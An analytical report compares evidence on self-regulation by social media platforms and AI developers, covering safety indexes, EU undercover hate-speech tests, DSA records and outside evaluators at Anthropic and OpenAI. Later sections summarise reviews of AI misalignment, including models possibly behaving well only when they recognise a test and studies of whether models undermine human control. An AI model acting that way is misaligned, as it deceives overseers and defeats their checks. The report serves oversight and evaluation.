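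The institute also told reviewers about the Chinese rules that apply to each domain, and it concedes that the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek largely reflect those rules. This is sensible if the aim is to judge how safe a company is, but it makes these grades a poor measure of what the companies would do voluntarily.

### Do other weights change the order?

Suppose that a reader cares mostly about harm that AI is doing now and gives the Current Harms domain half of the total weight, with the other five domains sharing the rest equally:

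score = ½ × Current Harms + ½ × average of the other five domains

Meta's D− for current harms is worth 0.7 and its other five grades average 1.12, so its score is the mean of those two numbers, 0.91. The table below shows the scores for all nine companies, calculated the same way.

| Company | Equal weights | Half the weight on current harms | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.55 | 2.61 | none |
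| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.06 | none |
| Google DeepMind | 1.95 | 1.97 | none |
| Meta | 1.05 | 0.91 | 4th to 6th |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.68 | 1.09 | 5th to 4th |
| Z.ai | 0.57 | 1.02 | 6th to 5th |
| xAI | 0.45 | 0.27 | 7th to 8th |
| DeepSeek | 0.23 | 0.42 | 8th to 7th |
| Mistral | 0.12 | 0.07 | none |

The equal-weight scores are lower than the published ones because the institute rounds domain grades down to the nearest letter and does not publish the decimals. This is also why Alibaba Cloud starts ahead of Z.ai here. The published totals limit how large the missing decimals can be, and within those limits both companies still overtake Meta. The swap between xAI and DeepSeek is less certain.

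So the top three stay the same under this change, but Meta's fourth place depends on the weights. Based on the letter grades, Alibaba Cloud passes Meta once current harms count for about 40% of the total.

Removing the existential safety domain tests whether the institute's views drive the ranking, and it makes almost no difference. Only Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which were already practically tied, could change places. The institute's concern with existential safety lowers every company's overall score, since none got more than a D+ in that domain, but it does not explain which company ranks first.

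Reweighting cannot correct problems in the grades themselves. Alibaba Cloud earned its C− for current harms largely through good results on standard safety tests. Meta's D− partly reflects a $375 million jury finding over children's safety. That finding seems to concern Meta's social platforms more than its AI models, so Meta's record as a social media company may have lowered its grade as an AI developer.

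The two AI indexes rank the eight companies they share broadly similarly. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI take the top three places among the eight on both. DeepSeek is the main exception, ranking fourth for transparency and seventh for safety. It publishes more than most about how it built its model, but it has no safety framework. The similarity is weaker confirmation of the rankings than it looks, because both indexes rely mostly on what companies choose to publish.

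### Google and Meta in both sectors

Google and Meta have scores on the platform index and on both AI indexes.

| Index | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking Digital Rights, 2025 | 49% (2nd of 14) | 47% (3rd of 14) |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index, 2024 | 47 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index, 2025 | 41 of 100 (5th of 13) | 31 of 100 (9th of 13) |
| AI Safety Index, 2026 | 2.01 of 4.3 (3rd of 9) | 1.32 of 4.3 (4th of 9) |

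In the 2025 results, both companies appear to regulate themselves better as platforms than as AI developers, Meta by 16 points. If the 2024 transparency index is used instead, Meta's AI work scores 13 points higher than its platforms. The 2024 edition, published in May 2024, is arguably the better match for Ranking Digital Rights, which assessed policies in force that August. Meta became more secretive about its models between the two editions, but the index's questions also changed, and nobody knows how much of Meta's 29-point drop is due to each.

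A company's percentage score on any of these indexes depends on how hard the questions are. If Ranking Digital Rights replaced ten easy indicators with ten that no company meets, every platform's score would fall without any change in conduct. No one has tried to make the questions for platforms and AI developers equally hard, and it isn't obvious what that would mean. Disclosing how a company handles government demands for user data and disclosing how much computing power it used to train a model impose different burdens and benefit the public in different ways.

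Ranks are no easier to compare, because they depend on which other companies each index grades. Google's second place among platforms puts it ahead of companies such as Samsung and VK, while its fifth place for AI transparency puts it behind IBM and Writer, which run no social media platform. The 43 services in the platform index include email, cloud storage and voice assistants as well as social media, so Google's 49% is not a grade for YouTube alone.

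The scores do support a comparison between Google and Meta. Google scored higher on all three of the latest indexes, narrowly as a platform and by more as an AI developer. Other owners show no common pattern. Amazon tied for last on the platform index but ranked sixth of 13 for AI transparency. Musk's companies fell in the rankings in both sectors, X from first to seventh among platforms and xAI from fourth to seventh on the safety index. Microsoft, which replaced X in first place on the platform index, declined to take part in the 2025 transparency index for AI.

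## Outside tests and records of what companies did

Since 2016, outsiders have repeatedly tested one promise by social media platforms. The testers pose as ordinary users, report hateful posts to a platform and record what happens, much as the FTC sent teenagers to buy cinema tickets. The evidence about this promise therefore does not depend on what the companies publish.

### Reporting posts undercover

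In May 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed with the European Commission on a code of conduct against illegal hate speech. They promised to review most valid reports within 24 hours and to remove posts where necessary. The Commission presented the code as self-regulation, but Michalon (2025), in *The role of civil society organisations in co-regulating online hate speech*, classes it as co-regulation because the Commission promoted it, took part in the negotiations and set up the test of the companies' compliance. That label seems right, since a public authority checked the companies' conduct from the first year.

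Each round lasted six or seven weeks and usually worked like this:

1. Organisations that specialise in fighting hate speech, most of them non-profit groups, found posts that they judged illegal under their own country's law.
2. They reported each post through the form that any user sees, without saying who they were.
3. They recorded how soon the platform reviewed the report, whether it removed the post, and whether it told them the result.
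4. If the platform ignored the report, they often sent it again as "trusted flaggers", a status that platforms give to selected organisations along with a direct reporting channel.
5. They sent their records to the Commission, which published the averages.

The results below come from the European Commission's *Code of Conduct on countering illegal hate speech online* (2016), its successors of 2017, 2018 and 2019, and *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2020), with later editions in 2021 and 2022. The size of the fifth round comes from PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission publishes EU Code of Conduct on countering illegal hate speech online*.

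| Test period | Reports | Reviewed within 24 hours | Posts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–November 2016 | 600 | 40% | 28.2% |
| March–May 2017 | 2,575 | 51.4% | 59.1% |
| November–December 2017 | 2,982 | 81.7% | 70% |
| November–December 2018 | 4,392 | 88.9% | 71.7% |
| November–December 2019 | 4,364 | 90.4% | 71% |
| March–April 2021 | 4,543 | 81% | 62.5% |
| March–May 2022 | 3,634 | 64.4% | 63.6% |

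People often date the fifth round's figures to June 2020, when the Commission published them, but the testers had finished before the pandemic. One group of testers later suggested that the pandemic had distracted platforms from hate speech. That might explain the drop in 2021, but not why reviews became much slower again in 2022.

Removals fell mainly for the worst material. Between 2018 and 2022, the removal rate for posts calling for murder or violence fell from 85.5% to 69.6%, while the rate for posts that used defamatory words or pictures about a group hardly changed, going from 58.5% to 59.1%. If companies had only become more careful about free speech, the rate for defamatory posts would probably have fallen more than the rate for calls to violence.

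The early rise is impressive, but it is hard to say how much of it the code caused. The first round took place about five months after the companies signed, so it was not a true baseline. It also included 44 reports to services outside the code, and without them the removal rate would have been about 30%. The German group jugendschutz.net began similar tests of Facebook, YouTube and Twitter in April 2016, which could provide an earlier baseline for one country. The Commission first tested TikTok about six months after the platform signed, so the official rounds have no true baseline for it either.

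The averages also depend on who sends the reports. The Commission says its samples are not statistically representative, and results differ widely between countries. In a separate test that Michalon describes, platforms assessed 98% of reported posts in Slovakia and 2% in Romania. With equal numbers of reports from the two countries, the average would be 50%. With three Slovak reports for every Romanian one, it would be 74%, even if the platforms behaved the same way. Changes of a few percentage points between rounds therefore mean little. Even YouTube's jump in removals from 58.8% in 2021 to 90.4% in 2022 may partly reflect a different mix of videos, since each figure is based on only about 500 reports.

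### Did companies learn to serve the testers?

The Commission told companies roughly when to expect a round, but not the exact dates. Testers also told Michalon that platforms could spot the unusual pattern of reports. One said that at the companies' European headquarters, "no one takes sick leave or goes on holidays" during a test. The testing organisations Michalon surveyed rated how well the official results represented everyday conduct at 2.70 out of 5 in 2019 and 2.74 in 2022.

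Several of these groups therefore ran their own tests, which the companies were less likely to expect. A French-led project called sCAN offers the best comparison, because its members collected data in two official rounds and in two of their own. With few exceptions, platforms removed a larger share of the reported posts within 24 hours during the official rounds, and sometimes a much larger share.

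From 2021, the International Network Against Cyber Hate (INACH), an umbrella group to which many testers belong, helped run "shadow" rounds with five organisations at a time. Companies mostly did worse in the first shadow round than in the official ones, but this is weaker evidence because the official rounds covered far more countries. A later project, SafeNet, avoided the timing problem by testing continuously, with 1,700 to 7,200 cases per platform. It found that most platforms fell well short of their promises in 2023–24.

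A Commission official told Michalon that companies probably did know about the tests but denied that this changed their behaviour. The Commission itself sounded less confident in June 2020, when, according to EU Neighbours South, it said that comparable evaluations at other times had shown "divergences in performance". The testers campaign against hate speech, so they have an interest in finding failures, but that interest was the same in both kinds of round and cannot easily explain the difference.

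Companies can also treat experts better than ordinary users all year round. In the official rounds, platforms removed posts reported by trusted flaggers at a rate 4.8 percentage points higher than other posts in 2018, and 25.4 points higher in 2022. These posts were not simply easier cases, since the organisations often used this channel for posts that a platform had already ignored. Some of the gap may come from reviewing a post a second time, but ordinary users cannot use this channel.

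digiQ, a Slovak organisation that takes part in the tests, found an even sharper contrast in 2025. According to INACH's *digiQ’s 2025 Annual Hate Speech Monitoring report*, platforms removed more than 85% of the illegal content that digiQ reported through channels for experts. When it used the form for ordinary users, Facebook took a median of 41 days to assess a report. TikTok took half an hour but left nearly 80% of the content online, so it would easily meet a 24-hour target while leaving most of the problem in place.

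### The round of late 2025

The Commission cancelled its rounds for 2023 and 2024 while it negotiated a new version of the code, and paid INACH to run shadow rounds instead. The new code became part of the DSA framework in January 2025, and the first official test under it ran from 3 November to 12 December. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Tiktok's assessment under code of conduct* (2026), 41 organisations in 24 countries sent 3,356 reports in that test, and platforms reviewed 57.7% of them within 24 hours and removed 60.6% of the content.

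The table leaves out these figures because the European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026) warns that the method had changed too much for comparisons with earlier results. Szczepanski (2026), in *Online Hate Moderation*, did compare them with 2022 and reported a slight decline in removals.

Measured removal rates can depend on how doubtful cases are counted. Every platform tested except X told the Commission that a significant share of the reports were either errors or disputed, meaning that the platform disagreed with the tester. Many of the errors seem to have occurred because testers used the wrong reporting channel. TikTok received 362 reports, of which 241 counted as valid and only 13 were disputed. It removed 67.7% of the content reported through ordinary channels and 83.8% of that reported through designated ones. If these rates apply only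 to valid cases, and TikTok removed nothing else, it removed between 45% and 56% of everything reported.

Excluding errors is fair when judging whether TikTok kept its promise. But ordinary users also choose the wrong form, so the remaining cases make the experience of reporting a post look better than it is.

Unanswered reports cause an even larger problem. INACH's *Monitoring Report 2026* (2026), which covers more than 2,000 cases from the same round, puts the share of reports that YouTube assessed within 24 hours at only 20%. However, YouTube gave no sign of having assessed 74% of the reports, so INACH could not time any review of them. Excluding those reports raises the share to 77%. In the Commission's factsheet for 2022, the time categories add up to 100% with no category for unanswered reports, although YouTube had replied to only 13.5% of them. Comparing the two years could therefore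 make YouTube look much slower even if only the way of counting unanswered reports had changed.

INACH found that platforms did considerably better on removals, speed and replies in late 2025 than a year earlier. The earlier test was a shadow round and the later one was official, so companies may have tried harder because they knew a test was coming. But the code also gained legal backing between the two tests, and the data cannot separate the two explanations.

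### Is removal the right thing to count?

The Commission never wanted companies to remove everything testers reported. In 2019 it called a removal rate of 72% satisfactory because some of the reported posts might be legal. The companies also disputed some of the reports. In 2022, Facebook disputed 15.5% of the cases and removed 69.1% of the posts. If Facebook was right in every dispute and left all the disputed posts online, it removed about 82% of the posts it should have removed.

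The test cannot detect the opposite mistake, removing legal posts. A platform that deleted every reported post would score 100% for both speed and removal. Testers could fix this by including posts that lawyers agree are offensive but legal, and publishing the removal rate for those too. Without this check, a rising score could mean better moderation or less caution about deleting posts.

The meaning of "removed" is also becoming less clear. In late 2025, testers in Spain, Portugal and the Netherlands found that X sometimes blocked a post only in their country and left it visible elsewhere. INACH considers this less effective than removal, but a local block may be what the law requires, because a post can be illegal in one country and legal in another. The more serious complaint is that testers often could not tell whether a post had been removed or only blocked locally.

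A removal rate also does not measure how many people saw a post before the platform removed it, and it leaves out posts that nobody reported. The tests measure well how a platform responds to a report, which was the central promise of the code, but they do not show whether users now encounter less hate speech.

### Records that platforms must file

The DSA has created a much larger source of evidence. When a platform removes or restricts something, it must give the affected user a "statement of reasons", and a copy goes into the Commission's public database. *Trading nuance for scale?* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) analysed 439 million of these statements, which eight platforms filed over four months from September 2023. Platforms made most of the decisions automatically and applied 99% of them across the whole EU and its closest trading partners. Automated decisions tended to be faster,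 while manual ones were more often limited to particular countries.

The law requires the records in the database, but they mainly document self-regulation. According to the European Commission, 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced platforms' own terms and conditions rather than removing content reported as illegal.

Data published under the DSA also provide some evidence about wrongful removals, which the undercover tests do not. Users have appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms, which reversed 30% of them. The platforms have therefore acknowledged millions of mistakes, but 30% is not the error rate for all moderation, because people are more likely to appeal when they think they have a good case.

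These records show only what platforms did about harmful content, whereas the pollution reports that King and Lenox used recorded what plants emitted. The platforms also write the entries themselves. *From Reports to Reality* (2025), a study of Instagram, suggests testing such records for consistency within a report, between reports, and over time. X fails the second test because it reported to the database that it moderated only by hand, but acknowledged in its transparency reports that it used automated tools. The database also does not record the language of a post, so researchers cannot use it to check whether a platform neglects users of smaller languages.

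*Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed?* (2026), a study by Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, a centre in a Danish ministry, examined the transparency reports that eight platforms published in February 2026. Snapchat's count of user reports about sexual exploitation and abuse of minors had fallen from 50,000 a month to about 100. The centre attributes the drop to a new way of reporting the figures. Readers comparing only the numbers over time might have concluded that Snapchat had almost eliminated the problem.

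The Danish study cites an analysis by the Danish organisation Digitalt Ansvar, which found that Meta cut the amount of moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74% during 2025. The centre links the cut to the policy changes Meta announced at the start of that year. The figure does not measure the change in how much harmful content users saw. If Meta mostly stopped acting on mild insults, for example, total moderation could fall steeply while the company continued to remove threats.

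Some evidence suggests that the cut went further than that. *Recht ohne Reichweite*, a German field test of the DSA, found that Facebook and Instagram removed a clearly smaller share of reported illegal content in 2025. Across the platforms it tested, only about half of such content was removed, even after users had complained and gone to dispute settlement. Because the German test and the Danish figure measure different things, their agreement about Instagram is more convincing.

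Test results and filed records sometimes differ. This table compares the results INACH's testers got as ordinary users with the platforms' own reports on illegal content for July to December 2025.

| Platform | Testers' reported posts removed | Actions per 100 items reported by all users |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 60% | 9 |
| X | 53% | 64 |
| Instagram | 39% | 19 |
| YouTube | 27% | 53 |

Facebook ranks first in one column and last in the other. Ordinary users probably send many mistaken reports, and they complain about fraud and copyright as well as hate speech. Mistaken reports cannot fully explain the difference, however, because Facebook took only three actions per 100 items reported by the DSA's trusted flaggers, who are officially recognised experts. Facebook may respond better to reports of hate speech than to reports of fraud, which made up much of what the flaggers sent. It may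 also count its actions differently from other platforms, and the Danish centre warns that the platforms' reports still contain errors and figures that are not comparable. Neither column alone is a safe basis for ranking the platforms.

### How outsiders can test AI developers

Some promises by AI developers, such as the White House commitment to publish reports on new models, are easier to check than the handling of hate speech. An outsider can test whether a safety report appeared on time just by counting the days between when the public could first use the model and when the company published the report. Archived copies of web pages prevent a company from quietly changing the record.

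The main difficulty is deciding what counts as a release. A company may call a model a "preview" while millions of people use it, or describe a new model as a minor update. The fairest rule is to measure the delay from the day any member of the public can use the model, whatever the company calls it. Some reports may never appear, as happened with Meta's Llama 4, so an average based only on published reports would leave out the worst cases.

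Checking whether generated images carry the promised marks takes more work. Wang and colleagues scored published documents, but for a field check, researchers would create images through each company's public products, download them, and look for three kinds of mark: a visible label, information stored in the file, and a watermark hidden in the image itself. They should then repeat the search after taking a screenshot of the image or posting it on social media, because either step can destroy the information in the file.

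Checking an image before and after upload could also show which company is responsible for a missing mark. If the image has a mark when it leaves the generator but not after someone uploads it, the developer marked it and the platform removed the mark. Google and Meta could fail at either stage because they both make generators and run platforms. However, outsiders may be unable to read a hidden watermark unless the developer gives them a detector, so failing to find a mark does not prove that none exists.

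The closest parallel to the EU's undercover test would be a test of the companies' promise to reward outsiders who report flaws. Testers could report comparable flaws through the public form and through any channel reserved for invited researchers, then record how soon the developer replied, whether it fixed the flaw, and whether it told the testers. Comparing the two channels would show whether experts get better treatment, as they often do on platforms. A 24-hour target would be reasonable for a first reply but not for a repair, since changing a model's behaviour can take much longer than deleting a post.

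A broader test could examine whether a model refuses dangerous requests. It would need several features that the EU's rounds lacked or acquired late:

- **Ordinary accounts.** Testers would buy access like other customers, in several countries and languages, because a company might give an official evaluator a different version.
- **Harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones.** A model that refuses every question about chemistry would otherwise get a perfect score.
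- **Secret and changing questions.** A developer that knew the questions could train its model to refuse them without making it safer in general.
- **Continuous testing.** Developers can change a model at any time, and a single test says little about its behaviour a month later.
- **Graders who do not know which company's model they are judging.** Two of them should score each answer separately, and the testers should publish how often they agreed.

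The number of attempts matters more here than it did for hate speech, because even a rare failure can be serious. If a model fails with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After 300 attempts without a failure, testers can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. They would need about 3,000 to show with the same confidence that it is below 0.1%. The result would apply only to requests like the ones they tried, and a determined attacker would look for others.

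Testers would also need permission, because sending hundreds of dangerous requests looks like misuse and a developer that followed its own rules would probably close their accounts. The platforms had agreed in principle to the EU's tests, and a similar agreement with AI developers could protect the testers' accounts. The testers should not tell the companies when the tests will take place.

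## Auditors and evaluators with access inside companies

Undercover testers can see how a platform or chatbot treats its users, but outsiders need the company's permission to read internal incident records or question its engineers. Some platforms have let outsiders in since the early 2010s, and in 2026 the leading AI developers began giving them much more access than before.

### How much a clean report should count

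An audit is informative only if a careless company would be likely to fail it. Suppose that an auditor gives a clean report to 95% of companies with sound safeguards and to 80% of companies with poor ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, then says:

odds that the safeguards are sound, after a clean report = odds before × (0.95 ÷ 0.80)

The ratio is about 1.19, so a reader who was 50% confident in a company's safeguards should become only 54% confident. A critical report from the same lenient auditor should change the reader's confidence much more, from 50% to 20%, because the auditor gives one to 5% of the sound companies and 20% of the poor ones.

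Nobody knows these percentages for real auditors of platforms or AI developers, so readers have to judge an audit by the conditions under which it was done. If the company chooses and pays the auditor, an auditor that criticises it may lose the next contract. Without an agreed standard, the company can dismiss any criticism as a matter of opinion. An auditor with little access may miss a problem, and a company that can cut or delay the report may let the public see only the favourable parts. Blocking the report is riskier for the company, because people who know that an audit took place will notice when nothing appears.

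### Voluntary assessments of platforms

Google, Microsoft and Yahoo founded the Global Network Initiative (GNI) in 2008 with human rights groups, investors and academics. Its members promise to protect privacy and free expression when governments demand user data or the removal of content. Every few years, each company hires a GNI-approved assessor, who reads internal policies, interviews staff and examines a selection of past government demands. The detailed report is confidential and goes to the GNI's board, which includes companies as well as outside groups. The board decides whether the company is making good-faith efforts to apply the GNI's principles, and the GNI publishes a summary.

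Every company passed in the rounds that the GNI published in 2014, 2016 and 2020. These results may well be accurate, since good faith is an easy standard to meet and a company that expected to fail would probably not join, but they don't help a reader compare the companies. The assessors also couldn't see everything, because companies may withhold trade secrets and legally privileged material, and American secrecy laws covered some national security demands. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, left the GNI over such secrecy in October 2013, after Edward Snowden's leaks about government surveillance.

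The Digital Trust & Safety Partnership, which a group of platforms launched in 2021, looks at moderation more broadly. Its framework lists 35 practices, and its first assessments, published in July 2022, covered about ten companies. The companies scored themselves on a five-step maturity scale, with higher marks for writing and enforcing content rules than for listening to users and supporting outside researchers. The partnership published only combined results, so readers cannot tell how any one company did.

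These scores are self-reports on a shared scale, but the low ones are believable because companies have little reason to invent weaknesses. The low scores are also consistent with Mündges and Park's study of the EU disinformation code, in which support for researchers received the lowest average grade.

Facebook's civil rights audit was far more critical. In 2018, under pressure from campaigners, the company hired Laura Murphy, a former head of the American Civil Liberties Union's legislative office. Murphy and lawyers from the firm Relman Colfax produced three reports, the last in July 2020. In the final report, the auditors credited Facebook with progress, including stricter rules against voter suppression. But they described several decisions as serious setbacks, above all Facebook's refusal to remove posts in which President Trump made misleading claims about postal voting. Facebook published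 the report and left the posts up. Sheryl Sandberg, then its chief operating officer, said the company would not make every change the auditors wanted.

Readers could have expected leniency from auditors whom Facebook had chosen and paid, so the criticism is more convincing. But the audit was a single project with no fixed standard that would let another auditor repeat it and measure change.

### How often Meta follows its Oversight Board

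The Oversight Board has operated since October 2020. Meta chose the first co-chairs, helped them choose the other original members, and funds the board through an irrevocable trust. The company must follow the board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law. It may reject the board's policy recommendations, but it must respond to them publicly.

By late 2025 the board had made more than 300 recommendations, and by its own count Meta had implemented about three quarters of them. The share depends on what "implemented" means. The board distinguishes between recommendations that Meta has published evidence of carrying out in full and those it carried out in part. Other categories cover work in progress and cases where Meta says it already did what the board asked. A strict count would include only recommendations with published evidence of full implementation.

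Recommendations also differ greatly in importance, but translating a policy into another language counts as much as changing how Meta treats heads of state. The board could also raise the share by asking for less. The record is still useful because outsiders can look up each recommendation and Meta's reply.

The board's main weakness is that it depends on Meta for information. By the end of June 2021 it had sent 156 questions about its cases, of which the company answered 130, partly answered 12 and declined 14. Answers can be incomplete even when the response rate seems good. In October 2021 the board said Facebook had not been fully forthcoming about "cross-check", a system of extra review for posts by prominent users. By then, press reports based on leaked documents had shown how large the system was.

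### Audits under the Digital Services Act

Each platform chooses and pays the firm that audits it each year under the DSA, but the law excludes firms that have recently sold the platform certain other services and limits how long one firm can keep auditing it. The platform must give the auditor access to relevant data and premises and answer its questions. The platform may remove confidential material from the published report, but the European Commission and the national regulator receive the full version.

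The first reports appeared in late 2024. Auditors generally found that platforms met most of their obligations and gave negative findings on a minority. A single negative finding makes the auditor's overall opinion negative, so the failure rate can look low or high depending on whether one counts findings or overall opinions. If 20 platforms each failed two of 50 obligations, 4% of the findings and all 20 overall opinions would be negative.

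Rates from different years or auditors are also hard to compare, since one auditor may split an obligation into several findings where another reports one. Anyone assessing a particular platform will learn more from which obligations it failed. The GNI's assessments don't provide similar detail, since every company passed.

### Why METR agreed with Anthropic but criticised its report

AI developers have no equivalent of the DSA audit. Their best-documented outside reviews come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Since 2025, METR has reviewed several reports in which Anthropic argues that its models pose a low risk of catastrophe.

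*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines one part of Anthropic's August 2026 report. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The three METR researchers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

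METR had more access the year before. For a 2025 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by its models, METR also received written answers to its questions, interviewed key employees, and read a draft critique by an internal Anthropic team.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument about misalignment on eight claims. The main ones are that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities, that known misalignment would do little harm, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably stop much of whatever remained.

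The METR researchers' best guess was that the risk from the models of July 2026 was indeed low. But they agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Their agreement therefore becomes less reassuring as models become more capable.

The researchers also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

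Such doubts can arise from the structure of Anthropic's argument. The company calls unknown severe and pervasive misalignment "very unlikely", but says its four supporting claims show only that it is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several moderately strong pieces of evidence can support a strong conclusion if they are largely independent, but they provide much weaker support if they share a flaw. One possible shared flaw, which Anthropic lists as a limitation, is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. If a model behaved well only when it noticed a test, both the current assessment and the company's experience with earlier models could be misleading.

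METR had published criticism before this. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined the section of Anthropic's February 2026 report on the danger that AI could automate research and development. METR wrote that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low.

### More access, more redactions

METR reviewed the risks from automated research again in November, with much better access. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic provided a private version of the August report and extensive other data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

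A companion report estimated that AI development at Anthropic had become very roughly twice as fast, mostly because of help from the models themselves. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company to reach this estimate, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). But Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying it was proprietary and could help competitors.

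METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but they can't check it. Mother Jones notes that later that month OpenAI published richer data about its own models and found only a small acceleration on a similar measure. The difference between the two companies may be real, but outsiders can examine the evidence for only one of them.

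The October review had little access and no redactions, while the November work had far more access and major redactions. Two cases can't establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense because the more an evaluator sees, the more of its evidence is likely to be secret, and the more the public has to rely on the evaluator's judgement.

### Six METR staff at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced a longer arrangement. Six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions in narrowly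 defined categories, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the removed material.

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages employees to share information with the evaluators as they would with a colleague working on alignment. Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for rivals, but says it will generally try to share such details when the stakes justify it. METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work.

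Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything, since some information would help malicious actors or competitors. It compares the evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners.

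METR's terms are also the best that Anthropic offers. Anthropic has three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, started in that tier.

Even these terms required negotiation. As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to a Reuters investigation carried in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

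### OpenAI's four agreements

In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had also promised evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, and the company linked them to the auditing clause of the White House accord, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. The agreements differ considerably:

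- **Apollo Research**, which studies whether models deceive their developers, has placed the largest team. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project by six people. They will examine whether training gives models an incentive to undermine human control, whether tests or internal use have revealed attempts to do so, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.
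- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful results. METR had proposed a broader survey. The two sides have provisionally agreed on a further study of OpenAI's monitoring.
- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, will judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests over six weeks from early December.
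- **Goodfire**, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns.

The blogger thezvi thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. That seems fair, and counting Goodfire as a fourth auditor would be misleading.

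Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually clear about the pilot's terms. Transluce is accepting no payment, although OpenAI covers computing costs. OpenAI must also approve the staff involved. The team will see a few models, including at least one internal-only model, and the models' written reasoning. OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. The full version of the findings goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

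Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can publish what employees say in interviews only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI may not demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

Critics focused on whom the evaluators can talk to. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, its team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships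 over time.

The approved list matters because people who know about problems may not be on it, and those who are may hesitate to share what they know. OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, reportedly over how they shared information with outside collaborators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, called Altman's September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back. Korbak has an obvious grievance, but Transluce's description of its access supports his point.

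### Does this exceed what platforms allowed?

The main objection to all these arrangements is that AI developers choose their evaluators and can redact the evaluators' reports. A defender could reply that no social media platform ever voluntarily let outsiders see as much. The table compares the terms of the arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who chooses and pays | Standard | Access | Who may cut or delay the report |
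|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNI assessments | Company, from an approved list | Shared principles on government demands | Policies, staff and selected cases | Full report confidential; GNI publishes a summary |
| Digital Trust & Safety Partnership, 2022 | Companies assess themselves | 35 shared practices | Internal staff only | Partnership publishes combined results |
| Facebook civil rights audit | Facebook | None fixed in advance | Staff and policies | Facebook published the reports, including severe criticism |
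| Oversight Board | Meta funds a trust and helped choose the first members | Meta's rules and human rights norms | Meta's answers to questions | Board publishes its own decisions |
| DSA audit (mandatory) | Platform, under legal rules on independence | The law and any codes the platform has signed | Legal right to data, premises and answers | Platform may redact the public version; regulators get everything |
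| METR's October review | Anthropic chooses; METR takes no developer's money | Anthropic's own argument | Internal version of the risk report | Anthropic could veto or redact but did neither |
| METR staff inside Anthropic | Same | No shared standard | Similar to Anthropic's risk teams | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute |
| Apollo at OpenAI | OpenAI chooses | Four agreed claims | Selected models, records and staff | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material |
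| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI chooses; METR takes no developer's money | No shared standard | Records of one training run | OpenAI may redact confidential material |
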